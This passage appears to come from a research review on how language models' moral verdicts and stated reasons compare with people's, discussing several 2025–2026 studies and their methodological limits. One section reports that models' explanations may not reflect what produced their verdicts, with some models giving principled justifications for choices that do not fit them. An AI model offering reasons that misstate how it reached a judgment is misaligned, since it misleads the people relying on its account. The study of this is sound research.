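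Epstein and colleagues suggest that future work should measure distance around the circle more directly. Any such measure assumes that values close together in Schwartz's theory are the easiest to confuse in a text, which isn't always true. The two experts who disagreed about the school drivers chose values from regions four steps apart on the ten-value circle. Scharfbillig and colleagues found that sentences expressing hedonism were 2.4 times as likely as expected to express tradition too, apparently because people enjoy traditional festivals. Those two values are directly opposite each other on the circle, so a model that labelled a sentence about a village feast only as hedonism would get no credit if the reference label was tradition. Yeste and Rosso warn of a similar danger in prediction, where a badly specified circle could suppress a real conflict between values that a text expresses.

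## Checking whether the same verdict rests on the same value

A model can give the same moral verdict as the majority but base it on a different value. Suppose a man promised to drive his neighbour to a hospital appointment but went fishing instead, and she missed it. Ana and Ben both say he acted wrongly, Ana because he harmed his neighbour and Ben because he broke her trust. An evaluation that records only verdicts would count this as full agreement.

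Small changes to the story would separate them. The table assumes that each cares only about the reason they gave.

| Story | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| He broke his promise and she missed the appointment | wrong | wrong |
| He broke his promise, but somebody else drove her there on time | not wrong | wrong |
| He had promised nothing, but she missed the appointment because he refused to drive her | wrong | not wrong |

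A model that reasoned like Ana would match Ben on every story of the first kind and on none of the others.

Naming the value behind one's own verdict is similar to value recognition, except that the story itself doesn't appeal to any value. It also differs from deciding which value should take priority, since Ana and Ben may rank harm and trust the same way in general and still give different reasons for their verdicts on this story.

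### Verdicts and reasons on 500 items

Machidon and colleagues collected reasons as well as verdicts for their 500 items. They took 100 from each of the five parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios. They kept clearly written items that seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than on factual plausibility or wording. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. Three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four smaller open models answered the same questions.

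In three parts of the benchmark, people and models chose their reasons from a fixed list:

- **Commonsense morality:** Is the action wrong? Anyone who said yes ticked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect.
- **Deontology:** Is this a reasonable excuse for not doing a duty? Annotators chose one status for the excuse, such as "irrelevant" or "morally wrong". If they treated the case as a moral one, they could also tick principles from the same list of ten.
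- **Justice:** Is the expectation reasonable? Annotators chose one reason, such as "deserved" or "not deserved".

For utilitarianism and virtue, annotators explained themselves in their own words, and the researchers did not code those explanations.

The frontier models matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, and the open models on 78.5% to 85.9%. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 88.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than a single person. But with three annotators and two possible verdicts, 88.1% agreement implies that all three agreed on about 82% of items. A model that matched the majority on 88.9% must then have matched a randomly chosen annotator on between 83% and 90%, so the best models give the same verdict as an annotator about as often as two annotators do.

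The table shows how much the reasons agreed. The principles row gives Jaccard overlap, and the other two rows give the share of matching answers.

| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two frontier models | Two open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 | 0.566 |
| Deontology principles | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 | 0.297 |
| Deontology status | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
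| Justice reason | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.573 |

An overlap of 0.420 isn't directly comparable with 88% agreement on verdicts, because there are far more ways to differ with ten boxes than with two answers. The useful comparisons are between figures in the same row.

### Which reasons the models favour

In commonsense cases, people, frontier models and open models all cited harm most often, at 41.3%, 34.7% and 37.7% of mentions respectively. The frontier models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% compared with 18.4%) and cited promise-keeping and truthfulness less often. In deontology cases, people cited promise-keeping most often, at 26.9% of mentions. The models cited it much less often and cited harm, respect and justice more often. If these patterns held for the fishing trip, a model would be more likely than a person to call it harmful or disrespectful and less likely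 to mention the promise.

Machidon and colleagues' conclusion that models emphasize harm more often than people do holds for their deontology items but not for their commonsense cases, where the models cited harm less often.

People and models differed most in how they classified excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), whereas frontier and open models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% and 55.8%). In one item, a driver says he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it morally wrong.

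On justice items, people chose "deserved" for 52.0% of their reasons and "not deserved" for 37.3%. The frontier models split almost evenly, with 44.0% and 46.0%. The open models chose "deserved" nearly as often as people did (49.5%), but gave some other reason in 13.8% of cases. Part of this difference comes from differing verdicts. For example, when a seller said he deserved a customer's recommendation because he had sold the customer a nice truck, all three annotators agreed, but the frontier models did not. Such items show disagreement about the verdict rather than different reasons for the same verdict. Researchers could exclude them by comparing reasons only where the verdicts match.

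### How much the form explains

Machidon and colleagues interpret these results as systematic divergence in moral grounds. That claim should be judged against how much people's reasons overlap with each other's, and that overlap is low. On commonsense principles, a model's reasons overlap with a person's about five-sixths as much as another person's do. On deontology principles, the gap between model-person and person-person overlap is only 0.03. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures, and the five annotators share a broadly Central European background. A more varied group might agree less among themselves, which would make the models look more typical.

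Overlap also depends on how many boxes each annotator ticks. Suppose Ben ticks only promise-keeping, and a model ticks promise-keeping, harm and respect. Their overlap is only 0.33, even though the model ticked the one value Ben chose. When both annotators tick more boxes, their overlap by chance rises. Two annotators who each ticked one of the ten boxes at random would have an average overlap of 0.10, but if each ticked three at random, it would be 0.20. The models' high overlap with each other could therefore come partly from longer lists, and their low overlap with people partly from a difference in list length. Reporting the average number of boxes ticked would show how much this matters.

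The deontology principles are also hard to compare because the annotators' and the model's choices may come from partly different items. An annotator who marks the toll-booth excuse as irrelevant may never reach the list of principles, while a model that marks it as morally wrong can go on to tick several. Some of the contrast over promise-keeping may therefore reflect which cases each side treated as moral.

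Even the toll-booth item is ambiguous. Someone can believe that stealing a car is wrong and that the theft has nothing to do with the toll, but the form allowed only one status. The models' answers may reflect a misreading of the question rather than a different view of theft or tolls.

The single-choice fields still provide the best evidence of a real difference. If a model always gave the reason most popular with people, it would match a random person at least as often as two people match each other, just as an oracle's score can't fall below the agreement rate. The models matched people less often than people matched each other on both fields (53.7% against 63.2% for the status of excuses, and 64.8% against 72.7% for justice), so they must often have chosen a less popular reason. The published figures combine open and frontier models, though, so some of the shortfall may be due to the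 open models.

Without a retest, it is also unclear whether people's overlap of 0.420 reflects stable differences or arbitrary choices between reasons that they all accept.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Ticked boxes record the reasons people and models give for their verdicts, which may not be what produced them. Machidon and colleagues accept this and make no claim about causes. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts and 48% collected justifications, but none tested whether the models reached their verdicts for the reasons they gave.

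There is some reason to doubt that the considerations in a model's explanation are what cause its verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models everyday disputes from a Reddit forum and varied the form of the task. They had the model explain itself either before or after giving a verdict, and they also moved or removed the instructions. Two structured versions of the task produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, and all three versions tested agreed in 35.7% of cases. When the task stayed the same, the models contradicted themselves only 4% to 13% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the researchers balanced the test sample across verdicts and so included many ambiguous disputes. But if the form of the task can change the verdict, the considerations in the explanation can't be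 its whole cause.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for mismatches between the choices models made and the justifications they gave. They gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas, including one about a broken promise. Other language models graded the answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The graders placed 86% of answers in the top two stages, and the average differed by only a third of a stage between dilemmas. Most models chose actions that fitted their justifications. A few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either action at any stage. The stages also don't identify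 which value is involved, since an answer at the highest stage could appeal to harm or to trust.

The altered versions of the hospital story suggest a better test. If a model cites only harm but still condemns the man when his neighbour arrives on time, its verdict can't rest on harm alone. Researchers could test people in the same way, since people may also invent reasons after reaching a verdict.

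### What the models' uniformity adds

Two frontier models overlap on commonsense principles at 0.687, far more than two people do. If each model chose at random among the reasons that fit a case, their choices would differ more. Even allowing for longer lists, this suggests that the models differ from people in similar ways. Similar training data and methods could explain this, but the study did not test causes.

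Agreement among the models does not make their reasons better, because readers who share a bias also agree. Three models that all cite respect therefore provide less evidence than three independent readers would. Anyone who checks one frontier model against another will often get the same reasons from both.

Models also tend to favour the same values, which is a separate question from whether they cite the same ones. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 15,000 questions based on requests for advice. Each question offered four courses of action that expressed different Schwartz values. The researchers calculated how often each model chose each value, then correlated these profiles between models. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between pairs of the 47 human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

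This contrast is partly statistical. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so a person's share for a value is typically off by about three percentage points, compared with less than one for a model. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4% of the time. Both facts make people look more varied than they are. The average human profile correlated with the average model profile at 0.99, so a model can rank values much as the average person does and still represent few individuals.

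### Do models cite fewer values?

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured the range of values that people and models mention. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same kind of forum, along with 51,776 human verdicts and the reasons given for them. A language model first rewrote the dilemmas to disguise their origin. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, about 32 times on average. An automatic classifier extracted the values from every reason, and the researchers grouped the 3,783 different expressions it found into 60 values.

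| | People | Models | Models given human value profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions that go to the top ten values | 35.2% | 81.6% | 51.3% |
| Diversity of values within a dilemma, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

People and models shared nine of their top ten values, but the models relied much more heavily on the most common ones. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The difference in the diversity of values mentioned was greatest on the dilemmas that divided people most.

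Some of this narrowness comes from the comparison itself. Asking one model 32 times is more like asking one person 32 times than asking 32 people. The prompt also told the models to be impartial evaluators and explain themselves concisely, whereas forum users wrote as they pleased. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) printed the prompt in an earlier version of the paper.

The top-ten shares may also exaggerate how rarely models mention other values. Values outside both top-ten lists account for at least 62% of people's mentions and at most 18% of the models', a ratio of more than three to one. Yet in the paper's list of values that models neglect most, the largest difference, for inclusivity, is only 41%. Both results can be right if the list compares raw counts and the models mentioned more than twice as many values in total. Then the models cited the rarer values not much less often than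 people did, but repeated autonomy and care far more. Answer length is known to complicate such counts. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) warns that longer answers can contain more moral words, although its own results held under a measure less sensitive to length.

The right-hand column of the table shows that the range can widen when researchers prompt models with samples of the values that people tend to cite on each topic. The average gap between models and people in the share of "acceptable" verdicts also fell, from 22 percentage points to 8. Supplying the values was bound to widen the range somewhat, but it was not bound to bring the verdicts closer.

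Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that results also depended on the task. They used an existing benchmark in which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain. Three frontier models earned 68% to 72% of the available marks when they wrote ordinary analyses. When the models wrote checklists instead, they covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed.

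This is good evidence that short answers leave out considerations a model can name, but the coverage figures are probably too high. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the automatic judge was lenient. The study also has no second philosopher's checklist, so it can't show how much two experts would overlap. The models added more than twice as many points of their own as the philosophers did, but about 59% of the models' additions concerned practical wisdom, framing or uncertainty. The models added slightly fewer points than the philosophers about consequences, and more about duties, rights and autonomy (397 compared with 237).

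A model that never mentions trust when it condemns the fishing trip may therefore still list trust when asked for everything that matters. Researchers need both answers to tell whether the model missed trust or gave it little weight.
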